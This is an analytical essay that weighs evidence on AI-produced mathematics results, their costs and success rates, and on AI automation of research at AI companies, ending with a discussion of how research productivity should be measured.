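Companies are more likely to announce solved problems than failed attempts, so a list of successes is weak evidence of how hard the remaining problems are. OpenAI's October release is more informative because it came with a count of attempts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 major open problems and produced 722 papers on 372 of them. OpenAI lists 63% of the 372, or about 234, as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

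The success rate also depends on which problems the company chooses. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing power per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. There were 17 attempts per full solution, so if failed attempts cost the same, each solution cost $1,700 to $17,000, excluding the cost of developing the model.

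Mathematics also suits AI because checking a proof can take little work. The proof-checking program Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so a model can make many attempts and keep one that passes. A person still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reports that 290 of OpenAI's October theorems came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not cover the paper's main theorem. There is no equivalent test for a new drug or a theory of inflation, so success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where each trial takes years.

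### Were mature fields exhausted?

These results count against the view that the problems left in mature fields were beyond reach. The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture takes 57 pages, which is long but not unusual for a mathematics paper. People could have written it if they had known what to look for. Huiberts recalls that some researchers expected the conjecture to be true and others false, while most would not have bet either way. Anyone who spent those years trying to prove it could not have succeeded, however able they were.

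Most of the 4,000 problems remain unsolved, though, and they may be much harder than the solved ones. The results also do not show that important discoveries are easy to find in general. Huiberts expects the Hirsch disproof to have little practical relevance, because real simplex software uses tricks that the conjecture does not cover. A solution to a famous problem may add nothing to crop yields or economic growth, the outcomes that Bloom and colleagues measured.

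The reason AI succeeded where people had failed is less clear. It might be more able than human mathematicians, but it might also have made more attempts, known more of the literature or worked faster.

Suppose each serious attempt on a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If specialists make 200 independent attempts over several decades, they have an 18% chance of solving it. If an AI system of the same ability makes 5,000 independent attempts in a week, its chance is over 99%. An observer who saw only the outcome might conclude that the AI was far more capable.

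The October figures limit how much this explanation can account for. Leech and colleagues estimate that three hours of computing corresponds to between 1 million and 20 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They conclude that OpenAI could not have used swarms of 10,000 agents on a typical result. Dozens of attempts would still fit within that estimate. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for some of the most striking results, including one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, so the three-hour average does not show how much computing those results took.

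Broad knowledge seems to have helped. The zeta function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which is easier for someone who knows both. Another paper, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. A human specialist might have waited years for colleagues in neighbouring areas to prove them. If the burden of knowledge partly held mathematicians back, a system that has read most of mathematics would have an advantage even if it reasoned no better than they do.

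The Hirsch disproof is harder to attribute to speed alone. Huiberts reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest counterexample the disproof provides has 10^(10^19) dimensions. No computer could have found that by testing shapes one at a time, so the model needed an argument. But it could have found the argument either through unusual insight or by discarding thousands of bad ones.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by using these 4,000 problems for the comparison of model generations proposed earlier and publishing every attempt. If an older model given 100 times as many attempts solved as many problems as a newer one, persistence would explain much of the newer model's advantage. Researchers could test the role of breadth by limiting which papers each model can consult, although they could not easily remove what it learned in training.

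### Automation inside AI companies

At Anthropic, the share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

METR, whose task-length tests appeared earlier, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining whether progress had sped up too, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

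Other ways of analysing the tests give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

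METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. AI systems can check their own work most easily on such tasks, as in mathematics, so progress on vaguer problems may have been slower.

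According to Chan and colleagues, Google reports that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though how much they use it depends on the task.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug their successors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but faster releases do not necessarily mean faster growth in capability.

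AI could also contribute greatly to a company's gains without speeding up its progress. If AI research gets harder as it advances, progress would slow without more research effort, and AI may be offsetting part of that slowdown. Test scores tracked over several years, like those METR used at Anthropic, could show whether Google's progress has sped up, but an executive's general impression cannot.

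### More work per person without much faster progress

An automation share of 26% implies a modest increase in work per person. If people do as much work as before and AI's work makes up 26% of the new total, the total rises by 35% (1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35). If the added tasks are worth only a tenth as much as the old ones, perhaps because nobody would have bothered with them before, useful work rises by 3.5%. The gain could be larger, because the 26% excludes tasks on which AI helped under closer supervision.

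Research progress also grows less than proportionally with the amount of work done. In the simple model from the previous section, where computing power makes up two-thirds of research input, 35% more labour raises total input by only about 11% if the number of chips stays the same. If AI eventually did 90% of the work and the number of tasks completed per employee rose tenfold, research input would increase by a factor of only about 2.15 (10 to the power of one third). Some of that gain would offset the growing difficulty of the research.

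Counting completed tasks or lines of code would therefore show a tenfold rise in output per researcher, while measuring the technology itself would show a much smaller change. Axiom's project is an extreme case. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Even if all 31 worked on each of the 24 days, the project produced about 58,000 lines of checked code per person per day. That figure reflects what the agents can do and how many of them Axiom could run, and is almost no evidence of how productive the 31 people were.

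### What belongs in the denominator

Once AI does research, dividing research output by the number of human researchers leaves out a growing part of the labour. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers and, without hiring anyone, starts spending as much on running AI systems as it does on salaries. Suppose also that the systems do as much work as 9,000 more people, and that progress doubles in speed. The table leaves out spending on experiments.

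| Measure of research input | Change in input | Progress per unit of input |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | none | doubles |
| Spending divided by wages | doubles | unchanged |
| Work in human equivalents | rises tenfold | falls by 80% |

All three rows describe the same company. Progress per human researcher helps an employer judge how much a team can achieve, but it can rise even if the researchers themselves don't change.

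Dividing spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, at least includes the cost of AI. But if the average wage is $100,000, then $100,000 of AI work counts as one researcher, whether it replaces one person or a hundred. If the price of AI work halves, a company can buy the same work for less, and measured research productivity rises even though each hour of work yields no more discoveries.

Human equivalents come closest to what forecasters need when they estimate r, the returns to research effort, because they are predicting what a larger research workforce would achieve. Calculating human equivalents requires an estimate of how long people would have taken to do the same work. That is feasible for debugging a program, but not for a proof that people had failed to find. For example, nobody knows how many more years mathematicians would have needed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

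Computing power used for experiments should be counted separately, since extra AI researchers may achieve little without it. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and the AI systems that do research. Analysts could use those figures, along with a consistent index of capability, to tell whether AI labour has made each unit of research effort more productive or companies are just using much more effort.
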